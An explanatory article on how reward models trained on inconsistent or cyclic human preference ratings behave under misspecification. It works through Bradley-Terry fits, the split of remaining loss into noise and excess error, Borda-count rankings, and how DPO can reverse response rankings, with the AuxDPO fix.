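# Learning from inconsistent human ratings when no setting of the model can reproduce them: misspecification, label noise and residual error

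## What does it mean that no setting of the model can reproduce the ratings?

Reward learning fits a function to human judgements of quality, so that a computer can score cases no person has rated. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences between its responses, fit a reward model to those preferences, and then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that gives each response a single number. These numbers should predict which response raters would prefer.

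A neural network has parameters, values that training changes step by step to bring the predictions closer to the data. A setting of the model is one choice of values for all the parameters, and the model class is the set of functions that all the possible settings produce. There may be no setting that reproduces all the human ratings, and more data does not solve this problem. Raters contradict one another, the network may hardly distinguish two responses that people judge very differently, and some patterns of preference do not fit on a single scale.

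### Collecting the ratings

The simplest way to collect a rating is to show someone one response and ask for a score from, say, 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). Most RLHF projects ask for comparisons instead. The rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, often on a scale that also records how much better it is. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without ties. Developers commonly discard the degree of preference before training, so a typical record holds a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one.

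The amount of inconsistency that reaches the learner depends a good deal on how the ratings are processed before training. For Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people independently judge each comparison on a scale from −3 to +3. They kept the three judgements that agreed best and dropped the comparison if even those lay more than two points apart. Otherwise they averaged the three and rounded to the nearest whole number, so the remaining labels are more consistent than the original judgements. Comparisons with a rounded average of zero stayed in the release of 40,476 samples, but the team did not train reward models on them.

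Other datasets have far fewer ratings per comparison. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports experiments on four preference datasets, one of which has only a single rater for most comparisons. For those comparisons, we can't tell from the data whether a second rater would have agreed.

### From comparisons to scores

To turn comparisons into scores, a learner needs a rule that links the two. The usual one comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Under the Bradley-Terry model each option has a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the scores:

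P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of log 2 (about 0.69) gives two in three, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Equivalently, the score gap equals the log-odds of the preference, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that A wins.

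*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions under which human choices follow this curve. Each response has a fixed utility for its prompt. Each rater adds a personal bias to each response's utility and picks the response with the higher total. If the differences between these biases follow a standard logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. If they follow a normal distribution, the result is an older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. On this reading, the randomness in the formula comes from which rater is drawn, so the formula is a claim about how raters differ.

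Training then needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions miss. For comparisons the standard choice is cross-entropy. If raters chose response c over response d, the loss on that record is

−log σ(r(c) − r(d)).

For a comparison between two responses, the loss is small when the winner's score is well above the loser's, and it grows steadily as the loser's score rises above the winner's. For numerical ratings, the standard choice is squared error, (f(x, y) − rating)², where f(x, y) is the model's prediction for response y to prompt x. The learner averages the loss over the dataset and looks for the setting that minimizes this average.

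### Realizable and misspecified preferences

Preferences are realizable if some member of the model class exactly reproduces the probability, for each prompt and pair of responses, that one response beats the other. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that if the model class contains a Bradley-Terry score that reproduces these probabilities, minimising the cross-entropy recovers them for practically every pair that the data compares.

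That result applies to unlimited data. For finite samples, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) bounds the estimation error of maximum likelihood, which for comparisons means minimising the cross-entropy. The bound assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds. Sun and colleagues show that a neural network's predicted probabilities also approach the true ones as data grows, provided that the true reward is smooth enough and training gets close enough to the lowest loss.

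The learner recovers only the pattern in the labels. Raters may systematically prefer familiar formats or concise answers. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that Bradley-Terry scores can represent such a preference, and the fitted reward absorbs it. So preferences can be realizable, meaning that some setting of the model reproduces them, and still be a poor guide to quality.

Misspecification means that no member of the model class reproduces the true preference probabilities, however much data there is. According to Pukdee and colleagues, the fit then converges to a projection of the true preferences onto the model class, which is roughly the closest match in that class. Learning is therefore no longer guaranteed to recover the true preferences.

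Pukdee and colleagues give a condition under which the Bradley-Terry form is certain to hold: for each prompt, the winning and losing responses are drawn independently from two separate sources. A developer can arrange this by having a "good" generator write all the winners and a "bad" one all the losers. Responses are not produced this way when people choose between two samples from the same language model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), names circular preferences and differences between annotators as two ways in which real preferences break the Bradley-Terry assumption.

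A model class is misspecified only relative to a particular target. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) show this for numerical ratings in *Pointwise or Pairwise*. They define the misspecification error as the smallest average squared gap between the model's predictions and the true mean ratings that any model in the class can achieve. Suppose that raters mark every answer to a medical question two points lower than an equally good answer about cooking, and that the model class cannot express this shift. No model in the class can then reproduce the mean ratings. But the shift cancels when one answer's rating is subtracted from another's for the same question, so a learner that fits these differences faces no misspecification. Fitting differences is not always better, however. For linear models, Lee and colleagues find that it can add more error from statistical noise than it removes from misspecification.

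### Three raters and three options

A small example shows most of the difficulty. Three raters, each perfectly consistent, rank options A, B and C. The first ranks them A-B-C, the second B-C-A and the third C-A-B.

| Comparison | Rater 1 (A-B-C) | Rater 2 (B-C-A) | Rater 3 (C-A-B) | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A, two to one |
| B or C | B | B | C | B, two to one |
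| C or A | A | C | C | C, two to one |

When their ratings are pooled, the raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This cycle of majority preferences is called Condorcet's paradox. If each rater is equally likely to receive any given comparison, each of these three preferences has probability 2/3.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same three probabilities to show why no reward model can match them. A probability of 2/3 has log-odds of log 2, so the scores would have to satisfy r(A) − r(B) = log 2, r(B) − r(C) = log 2 and r(C) − r(A) = log 2. When the three equations are added, the scores on the left cancel to zero, but the right side is 3 log 2, about 2.08. The total of the log-odds around a closed loop is called the cycle sum, and *Attention Limited Reward Learning* states the general rule that an exact Bradley-Terry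 reward exists if and only if every cycle sum is zero. This applies to a network of any size, because the argument relies only on each option having a single score.

### Three ways for a model to be too narrow

The rater's identity may be missing from the inputs. Suppose half the raters always prefer a terse answer and the other half always prefer a long one. A model that receives only the text cannot predict any individual's choice, but it can match the pooled probability of one half by giving both answers the same score. For this model the disagreement is label noise, meaning variation that its inputs cannot predict. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls such missing information hidden context, and notes that preference learning has to aggregate over it, intentionally or not, to give each option a single value. In the three-rater example, the aggregated preferences form a cycle,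 which no single set of scores can reproduce. If the model also receives the rater's identity, the cycle disappears because the model can hold separate scores for each rater. The first rater's scores fall from A to B to C, and widening the gaps between them brings the model arbitrarily close to that rater's choices.

A different problem arises when the model has to give near-identical options near-identical scores. Suppose two answers to a question about a drug dose are identical except that one says 5 mg and the other 50 mg. Raters give the correct answer a 5 and the dangerous one a 1. A standard reward model computes its score linearly from the language model's internal representation of the text, so if that representation barely changes with the extra zero, the score can barely change either. If the two scores can differ by at most 0.1, the model must predict that between 47.5% and 52.5%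 of raters prefer the safe answer, even if 95% do. In a more extreme example from Dong and colleagues, the representation drops one of two features, which makes two of the three responses indistinguishable, and the model must predict a preference of one half where the pooled preference is one third.

Finally, the model may have one score per option while the preferences form a cycle, which can happen even with a single rater. For example, a rater might compare a long, a medium and a short summary of the same report, each a little less accurate than the one before. A rater who overlooks small losses of accuracy prefers the medium summary to the long one and the short to the medium, because they are quicker to read. But the same rater prefers the long summary to the short one, because the loss of accuracy between them is too large to overlook. Raheja and Pochhi say that cycles arise in this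 way, when different attributes decide different comparisons. Knowing who the rater is or having a better representation of the text does not help here.

A better representation can even reveal a cycle in the ratings that a coarser one hid. A model that cannot tell two options apart treats them as one, and a cycle that runs through both may then disappear. Dong and colleagues observe that once the representation separates the two options, the model has to fit the cycle with a single score.

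### Fitting every label is something else

Modern networks are very large, and a large enough network can fit practically any set of training labels. This seems to conflict with the claim that no setting of the model can reproduce the ratings.

Saying that no setting of the model can reproduce the ratings means that none can represent the preference probabilities behind them. The preference probability is the share of choices that would go each way if raters from the same pool answered the same question repeatedly. A label records only one choice by one rater, and a network may match every label it has and still be unable to represent these probabilities.

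A model can fit every training label even when no setting reproduces the probabilities behind those labels, as the three raters show. Suppose that each of the three comparisons goes to one rater, drawn at random each time. The three labels form a cycle only if all of them follow the majority, with probability 8/27, or all go against it, with probability 1/27, so the chance of a cycle is 1/3. In the other two thirds of cases, the labels are consistent with a ranking, and a model with one score per option can fit them all by scoring every winner above its loser. Still, no setting of that model gives the majority's choice a probability of 2/3 in all three pairs.

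This kind of success is even easier with real data. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare language models. Arena data covered 130 models in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons. Comparisons that share no response cannot form a loop, so the labels cannot contain a cycle, even if raters would have produced one by comparing more pairs.

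Using several raters per comparison gives a slightly better estimate of the probability that a response is preferred. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses the fraction of annotators who preferred a response as a soft label, instead of a win or loss. With three annotators, that fraction can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the estimate is still coarse. Numerical ratings also require a distinction between the observed label and the underlying value. Lee and colleagues treat each observed rating as a true mean plus random noise, and they measure misspecification against the mean, so a network that memorises the noise does not reduce misspecification.

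If the model cannot reach zero error, a loss that stops falling above zero doesn't show whether training went well or badly. We also need to know how much of the remaining loss any model could have removed, and which scores the learner will settle on for A, B and C when none of the possible ones are right. Someone who has only the labels will want to know whether careless raters or a narrow model caused the error, since the remedies differ. The practical questions are when to stop training and whether the resulting reward is fit to optimise.

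## What is the remaining error made of?

Some of the remaining loss comes from the labels, and no model with the same inputs could remove it. The rest measures how far the model's predicted probabilities lie from the true ones. With cross-entropy, the two parts add up exactly to the remaining loss.

### The noise floor and the excess loss

Take a single comparison in which raters prefer A to B with probability p, while the model predicts q. A label for A costs −log q and a label for B costs −log(1 − q), so the expected loss is

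L(p, q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

If the model predicted the true probability, the expected loss would be

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

This is the entropy of the label, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Subtracting H(p) from L(p, q) leaves

KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p / q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − q)),

the Kullback-Leibler divergence from p to q, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. The expected loss on the comparison is therefore H(p) + KL(p ‖ q). The average of H(p) over all comparisons is the noise floor, and the average divergence is the excess loss.

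With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.199 when 95% of raters prefer the same response, 0.562 when 75% do, and 0.693 (log 2) when they split evenly. So a reward model whose loss stops falling at 0.56 may be predicting perfectly, if raters split three to one on every comparison. In the earlier drug-dose example, by contrast, 95% of raters prefer the safe answer but the model can't give it a probability above 52.5%, so the expected loss is at least 0.649, and only 0.199 of that is noise.

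Overconfidence also adds to the excess loss. If 75% of raters prefer A, a prediction of 50% adds 0.131 to the loss, while a prediction of 99% adds 0.596, even though it correctly favours A.

### The three raters in numbers

The three raters in the earlier example prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3. The noise floor is H(2/3) = 0.6365.

The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three options the same score. Rotating any set of scores round the cycle, so that B gets A's score, C gets B's and A gets C's, leaves the loss unchanged, because the pattern of preferences is the same for every option. The loss is also convex in the scores, so averaging several sets of scores never gives a higher loss than the average of their losses. Averaging the original set and its two rotations gives three equal scores, so no set has a lower loss than equal scores. Every prediction is then one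 half and the loss is log 2 = 0.6931, which is 0.0566 above the floor.

Fitting two of the comparisons perfectly raises the average loss to 0.807. Scores of 2 log 2, log 2 and 0 for A, B and C give the correct probability of 2/3 for A over B and for B over C. But they give C over A a probability of only 1/5, when the true probability is also 2/3.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) calls this kind of shortfall the minimizability gap. It is the difference between the lowest average loss that one function can reach on all comparisons and the lowest average reachable with a separate function for each. For cross-entropy on score differences, the gap is zero if the Bradley-Terry model holds and the model class contains the true reward. Here, each of the three comparisons can be fitted exactly on its own, so the gap is the whole 0.0566.

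The cycle accounts for only 8% of the cross-entropy but a quarter of the classification error, which is the share of labels that a model gets wrong. Predicting the majority's choice on every comparison gets 1/3 of labels wrong, and no model whose only input is the options can do better. The ranking A-B-C follows the majority on two comparisons, where it is wrong a third of the time, and opposes it on the other, where it is wrong two thirds of the time. Its average error is 4/9, and no other ranking has a lower one. The cycle adds the difference of 1/9, which is a quarter of 4/9.

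### What the features lose and what no score can reconcile

The internal representation from which a reward model computes its score is also called the features or embedding of the response. Dong and colleagues use this structure to split the excess loss again. For any two responses, let p̃ be the average of the true preference probability over all pairs with the same features. This is the best prediction that the features allow, before anyone asks whether a single score per response can produce it. Then

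excess loss = average of KL(p ‖ p̃) + average of KL(p̃ ‖ σ(r(A) − r(B))).

The average of KL(p ‖ p̃) is the embedding loss, the error from treating different pairs as the same. The rest of the error is the agreement cost, which measures how far the score differences are from producing p̃.

The split is exact because log(p / σ) equals log(p / p̃) + log(p̃ / σ), where σ is the model's prediction. The term log(p̃ / σ) is the same for all pairs with the same features, so averaging over those pairs replaces the factor p that multiplies it with p̃.

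Similar splits exist outside preference learning. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) proves a general version for any proper loss, meaning one whose expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. *Beyond calibration* (2022) uses the term grouping loss for the extra loss from giving the same prediction to cases with different true probabilities. A model can have a large grouping loss and still be calibrated, meaning that events it rates at 50% happen half the time. In an example from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, an event has probability 0.9 in half the cases and 0.1 in the others, and the model always predicts 0.5. It is perfectly calibrated, yet its loss is 0.368 above the minimum possible. Adjusting the predicted probabilities can't reduce this excess, because the model gives both kinds of case the same prediction.

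The agreement cost can remain even when the features keep every distinction. Dong and colleagues bound it from below using the cycle sum C, the total of the log-odds around a loop of three responses:

agreement cost ≥ (1/18) × average of κC².

Here the average is over triplets of responses, the log-odds are computed from p̃, and κ is the smallest value of p̃(1 − p̃) among the three pairs in a triplet. The bound applies to rewards whose predictions are no further from one half than p̃ is.

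The proof starts with the miss on each pair, which is the gap between the log-odds the scores should produce and the actual score difference. For a miss of size a, the divergence is at least κa²/2. Score differences cancel around a loop, so the three misses must add up to the cycle sum C. The sum of their squares is smallest when each miss is C/3, which gives an average divergence of at least κC²/18. For the three raters, κ is 2/9 and C is 3 log 2, so the bound is 0.053, just below the actual average divergence of 0.0566. With κ fixed, doubling C quadruples the bound. The bound is weak when raters are nearly unanimous on one of the pairs, because κ is then close to zero.

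Richer features separate more responses, so p̃ averages over fewer unlike pairs and the embedding loss falls. But averaging can also hide a cycle. Suppose the features do not distinguish A from C, and B loses to A two times in three but beats C two times in three. Then p̃ is one half for B against the merged pair. Equal scores produce this exactly, so the agreement cost is zero, while the embedding loss is 0.0566. Once the features separate A from C, the embedding loss drops to zero and the agreement cost rises to 0.0566, leaving the total unchanged.

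Richer features can't raise the best attainable loss if they contain all the information in the coarser ones and the model can express any function of its features as a score. The richer model can then reproduce every reward that the coarser one can, so its lowest expected loss is no higher. Dong and colleagues conclude that features can be too rich as well as too coarse, but this doesn't follow for the best attainable loss. They prove that their lower bounds on the two parts move in opposite directions, which is compatible with a total that never rises.

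### Limited data and unfinished training

So far the learner has had unlimited data and found the best scores. Real training adds estimation error, because the learner fits a finite sample instead of the true probabilities, and optimisation error, because training stops before the loss on that sample reaches its minimum. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, by Bottou and Bousquet, separates both from approximation error, which is the excess loss of the best function in the model class. For a reward model with given features, approximation error is the embedding loss plus the lowest agreement cost that any scores can reach.

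The measured loss of a trained model on new comparisons is the noise floor plus these three errors, apart from chance variation in the test labels. A larger model class reduces approximation error but tends to increase estimation error, while more examples reduce estimation error. When computing time is the limiting factor, Bottou and Bousquet show that optimising less accurately and using the time to process more examples can lower the total error.

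Estimation error can be far larger than the other parts. Suppose the learner has only three labels, which happen to favour A over B, B over C and A over C. Scores of 6 for A, 3 for B and 0 for C fit these labels with an average training loss of 0.033, far below the noise floor. On new labels from the same raters, the expected loss is 2.03. Noise accounts for 0.64 of this and approximation error for 0.06. The other 1.34 is estimation error, which comes from fitting three labels instead of the probabilities behind them. Further training would widen the gaps between the scores and raise the expected loss, so stopping training early can help.

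In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), Hüllermeier and Waegeman consider it safe to assume that, for very flexible models such as neural networks, the best function in the class is close to the ideal predictor. Under that assumption, most of the avoidable error comes from a lack of data. The assumption is reasonable for a network that reads both responses together and predicts the winner, but when preferences form a cycle, it fails for a reward model of any size that scores each response separately.

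### Measuring the two parts

Dong and colleagues measured embedding loss and agreement cost on synthetic preferences and three real datasets. For the synthetic data, they created several types of annotator, whose preferences combined a common ranking, a cyclic element that differed between types, and random variation. The preferences averaged over these types violate the Bradley-Terry model. Each item had a binary code as its features. The team varied how many digits the model could use, so items with the same visible digits shared one score.

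The real datasets were Jester, Sushi and MT-Bench, which contain people's ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi types and judgments of dialogue responses, respectively. The team converted the ratings and rankings into pairwise preferences. They used a pretrained language model to generate features for each item and varied the dimension of these features.

They ran each test for a fitted reward model and for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, a response's score is implicit and depends on how much more probable the response is under the trained model than under a fixed reference model. The same split into embedding loss and agreement cost applies to these scores.

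In all four settings, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the dimension grew. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. The paper shows these results as curves and does not list the dimensions of the minima.

The two parts change in line with the theory, but the intermediate minimum needs another explanation wherever the richer features contain the coarser ones. The synthetic codes are built this way, and every group has its own free score, so the best attainable total cannot rise as the features get richer. One possible explanation is optimisation error. The team measured the agreement cost using scores fitted by gradient descent, which may not have found the best ones. In the DPO tests, the team kept the language model fixed and averaged its implicit scores within each group. They did not refit the scores as the features changed, so the total could rise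 or fall.

The team also held out no data, and treated the observed win rates in the real datasets as the true probabilities. When few people judge a pair, chance alone can create apparent cycles, and finer features would expose those too. Only MT-Bench contains the kind of text that reward models usually score.

Another synthetic experiment alternated for ten rounds between fitting a reward and making high-scoring responses more common in the data. The total excess loss and the embedding loss both grew, while the agreement cost rose or fell depending on the dimension. Excess loss is averaged over the responses being compared, so it can grow when a system starts producing different responses, even if the raters have not changed.

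### What counts as noise depends on the inputs

The noise floor of 0.6365 for the three raters applies to a model that receives the options being compared but not the rater's identity. If the model also receives the rater's identity, the label is certain and the floor is zero. Scores of 6, 3 and 0 for each rater's first, second and third choice give an expected loss of 0.033. This equals the training loss on three labels above, but it also holds for new labels. Wider gaps between the scores bring the loss closer to zero.

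Removing information moves the border the other way. Suppose the model's input shows only whether an option is B, so A and C are identical. Given these inputs, either option is equally likely to win any comparison, so equal scores are the ideal prediction.

| What the model receives | Noise floor | Excess loss of the best fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each option is B | 0.6931 | 0 | 0.6931 |
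| Which option each one is | 0.6365 | 0.0566 | 0.6931 |
| Which option each one is, and who is rating | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The raters make the same choices in every row. The 0.0566 counts as noise if the inputs don't distinguish A from C, as embedding loss if the inputs do but the features don't, and as agreement cost if both do.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, both depend on the setting, including the inputs and the model class. In their example, adding a second feature completely separates two classes that overlap when the learner has only one. They also note that extra features make the model harder to fit. If a reward model keeps separate scores for each rater, for instance, each set is learned from fewer labels.

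Better inputs lower the noise floor on average, which more labels of the same kind cannot do, but they can make an individual outcome less certain. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the example of a property that seems almost certain not to sell until the learner finds out that it is a Park Avenue penthouse, which moves the chance of a sale closer to one half. Similarly, if 95% of all raters prefer one answer but the specialists among them split evenly, knowing that the rater is a specialist makes the prediction less certain.

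Pooled labels are not enough to determine how much a model's predictions would improve if it were given the rater's identity. Suppose that 75% of raters always choose A and the rest always choose B, or that every rater chooses A 75% of the time. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines the pooled preference as the average of the raters' individual probabilities, which is 75% in both cases. Without the rater's identity, the model's noise floor is also the same in both cases, at 0.562. Adding the identity lowers the floor to zero in the first case and leaves it unchanged in the second.

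*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that this ambiguity is unavoidable when each label is anonymous and raters must pick a winner. Such labels identify only the pooled preference. The same 75% could come from raters who pick at random half the time, because they have no preference, and otherwise choose A. Any test that uses only these labels to decide between two such explanations will be wrong at least half the time under at least one of them. But the explanations call for different responses, such as averaging the disagreement away, fitting separate preferences or asking the raters for more information.

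Asking raters different questions can separate these cases, even though two different raters disagree 37.5% of the time in all of them. When asked the same question twice, raters who are certain always give the same answer, while raters who are 75% sure give different answers 37.5% of the time. This assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, so a rater who remembers the earlier choice would look more certain than they are. Letting raters decline to choose reveals which ones pick at random because they have no preference, which asking twice does not.

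## What does the learner settle on when it cannot fit?

As data increases, a learner that minimises cross-entropy approaches the best-in-class fit, the member of the model class with the lowest expected loss. When the preferences are not realizable, this fit is a compromise that depends partly on factors unrelated to the raters' opinions, such as which pairs the developer asked them to compare.

### Maximum likelihood with the wrong model

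Minimising cross-entropy is a form of maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, asked what this method converges to when the model is wrong. He credits Berk and Huber with first raising the question independently, and says Huber gave very general conditions under which the estimate still converges.

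Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) derive the limit. Suppose the data come from a distribution g, while the model offers a distribution f_θ for each parameter value θ. As the data grow, the average log-likelihood approaches its expected value under g. Like the cross-entropy earlier, this value splits into two parts, a term that depends only on g minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence from g to f_θ. Maximising the expected log-likelihood therefore means minimising the divergence. If the divergence has a single minimum and some regularity conditions hold, the estimate converges to the θ that attains it. Statisticians call the corresponding distribution the KL projection of g onto the model.

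The projection can get one quantity right and others badly wrong. Suppose we fit an exponential distribution to the lengths of phone calls, which average ten minutes with a standard deviation of one minute. The maximum-likelihood rate is one over the average length, so the fitted distribution has the correct mean. But it implies that 39% of calls last less than five minutes, when hardly any do.

The usual standard error for the fitted rate is also wrong, because it assumes the data have the spread the model predicts. In this example it is ten times too large, and for other data it can be too small. The lecture notes describe a correction, the sandwich estimator, which estimates the spread from the data instead. The corrected standard error still measures only how far the estimate is likely to be from the KL projection. More data shrinks that distance but not the distance from the projection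 to the truth.

These derivations assume independent observations, but a preference dataset usually contains many ratings by the same people. According to a review by Shalizi, White's later book also covers dependent data, where the most one can expect is still convergence to the best approximation.

### The choice of pairs changes the answer

For comparisons, the KL projection minimises a weighted sum over pairs:

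sum of w(A, B) × KL(p(A, B) ‖ σ(r(A) − r(B))),

where p(A, B) is the true probability that A beats B and w(A, B) is the share of comparisons between A and B. If the preferences are realizable, one set of scores brings every term to zero, and the weights make no difference as long as the comparisons link all the options. If they are not, reducing one term can increase another, and the weights determine which pairs the model fits well.

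For the cyclic preferences of the three raters in the earlier example, the best fit gives all three options the same score when all three pairs are compared equally often. If 45% of the comparisons are A against B, 45% are B against C and only 10% are C against A, the best scores become 0.73 for A, 0.37 for B and 0 for C. The model then predicts that A beats B and B beats C 59% of the time each, but that C beats A only 32% of the time. If A against B is the rare comparison instead, the best fit ranks B first and A last. The raters' opinions are the same in both cases, and both results assume unlimited data.

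The measured loss covers only the pairs that people compare. If nobody compares C with A, the model can fit the other two pairs exactly and reach zero excess loss while still predicting that C usually loses to A.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines scores that do not depend on how often each pair is compared. They are the scores whose differences come closest, in squared error, to the log-odds of the pairs, with every pair weighted equally. An option's score is then its average log-odds against all the options, with its log-odds against itself counted as zero. In the three-rater example, each option has log-odds of log 2 against one rival and −log 2 against the other, so the scores are equal regardless of how often each pair comes up.

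This fixes the target, but the learner still needs a good estimate of the probability for every pair. That is hard to get in reward modelling because a response typically appears in only one comparison. Log-odds are also very large when raters are nearly unanimous, so the method has to cap probabilities near 0 and 1 to keep the log-odds finite.

### Average win rates and the Borda count

When every pair is equally common, the best fit has a simple description. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives, for each option A,

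sum over C of σ(r(A) − r(C)) = sum over C of p(A, C),

where C runs over the other options. The fit therefore predicts each option's average win rate correctly, just as the exponential distribution got the average call length right. It may still be wrong about every individual pair.

The ranking follows from this condition. The logistic function is increasing, so an option with a higher score has a higher predicted average win rate. The predicted averages equal the true ones, so options rank by their average probability of beating the others. This is the Borda count, a voting rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves the result for unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a learner that can give each option any score. The result depends on the uniform draw. All three options in the cycle have a Borda count of one half, yet the unequal weights above put A or B first.

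A Borda count records how often an option wins but not how much the choice matters to the rater. *Distributional Preference Learning* gives the example of a chatbot for college applicants, whose users say whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 55% of users have high incomes and find an answer slightly better without this information, rating it 5 instead of 4. The other 45% need the grant and rate the answer 9 with the information and 1 without it. The average rating is 6.25 with the information and 3.2 without it. A learner that fits the ratings by squared error learns these averages and includes the grant. A learner that fits comparisons scores the answer without the grant 0.2 higher, because that answer wins 55% of the time.

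The Borda count can also go against a majority. Suppose 50 raters rank three options A-B-C, one ranks them A-C-B and 49 rank them B-C-A. A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, but B beats C by 99 to 1. The average win rates are 51% for A, 74% for B and 25% for C, so B gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that 67% of raters prefer B to A, but only 49% do.

The learner can rank B first even when intensity of preference doesn't favour B. Suppose the first 50 raters value A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, the single rater at 10, 0 and 1, and the other 49 at 0, 2 and 1. The average values are 5.1, 1.48 and 0.5. A majority of raters agrees with the order of these averages on every pair, but the learner still ranks B first.

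Raters who understand this have a reason to lie. If the 50 raters who rank the options A-B-C report A-C-B instead, B's average win rate falls to 49% and their favorite, A, comes first.

*Distributional Preference Learning* shows that the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average utility if the deviations of individual utilities from the average are independent between options and have the same distribution for each option, apart from some unusual distributions. Ordinary slips of judgement may come close to meeting this condition, but utilities for a grant that matters a great deal to some users and hardly at all to others do not. The paper also proves that no method using only comparisons can recover the ranking by average utility in every case, because even unlimited comparisons of every pair do not contain enough information.

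A synthetic experiment in the paper shows how much Borda count can differ from average utility. The options are numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equals the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, the utility is either twice the number or zero, depending on a coin toss that the learner doesn't see. Average utility therefore still equals the number, and the best option is 1. But option 1 has a Borda count of 0.55, the same as option 0.45, because it loses to everything below 0.8 half the time. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

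The paper also reports tests of reward models trained on real comparisons, half judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The test prompts were designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on both halves, without labels showing which criterion applied, scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of the prompts. The rate was 52.4% for a model trained only on the helpfulness data and 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness data. Training on both criteria therefore produced a compromise between them, although these data do not meet the conditions of the Borda theorem.

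### How DPO can reverse the two best responses

The choice of pairs can skew what a model learns even when every label follows the Bradley-Terry model. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows this for DPO, which gives response a the implicit score β log(π(a) / π₀(a)). Here π is the trained language model, π₀ is the reference model, and a larger β keeps the two closer together. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it cannot produce every set of implicit scores. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO projects the true rewards onto the scores the model can produce, weighting each pair by its number of comparisons.

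The example has three responses, with true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so each response has probability 1/3. Apart from a shared constant, the implicit scores are α, −α and 0, where α = βθ. Raising the first response's score therefore lowers the second's by the same amount.

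| Gap in scores | True value | What the model can express | α that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First minus third | 1 | α | 1 |
| Second minus third | 2 | −α | −2 |
| Second minus first | 1 | −2α | −0.5 |

If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO sets α close to 1. The implicit scores are then 1, −1 and 0, which ranks the second response last even though it is the best. The model gives it a 12% chance of beating the first, but the true chance is 73%. With β = 10, the probabilities of the three responses become 36.7%, 30.1% and 33.2%, and the expected reward falls from 2 to 1.97. With β = 1, which allows a larger change, it falls to 1.85.

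The reversal also occurs with somewhat less lopsided data. If the other two pairs share the remaining comparisons equally, it occurs once more than about 65% of comparisons are between the first and third responses. With equal numbers of comparisons for all three pairs, α is negative and DPO correctly ranks the second response first.

A separate reward model that can give each response its own score would learn the correct gaps between scores from the same unlimited data. RLHF would then choose the θ that best balances reward against distance from the reference model. For β = 10, this is about −0.05, which raises the expected reward to 2.02. This comparison favours RLHF because it assumes the reward model fits perfectly. If the preferences formed a cycle, the reward model would be misspecified too.

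### The AuxDPO remedy

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number δ to each response's score during training. Unrestricted values of δ could fit the labels without the language model learning anything, so AuxDPO allows only values that would leave the RLHF solution unchanged if added to the rewards. When β is large, that solution depends on the rewards only through the average, over the reference model's responses, of the reward times the gradient of the response's log-probability. The allowed values are therefore those for which the same average, with δ in place of the reward, is zero. They can account for the part of the true reward that the language model cannot represent.

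In the three-response example, the gradients are 1, −1 and 0, so the restriction requires the first two responses to have the same δ. Setting δ to 1.5 for both and 0 for the third, with α = −0.5, gives total scores of 1, 2 and 0. These match all the true gaps exactly, so the solution no longer depends on how often each pair appears. With β = 10, α = −0.5 gives θ = −0.05, the RLHF solution.

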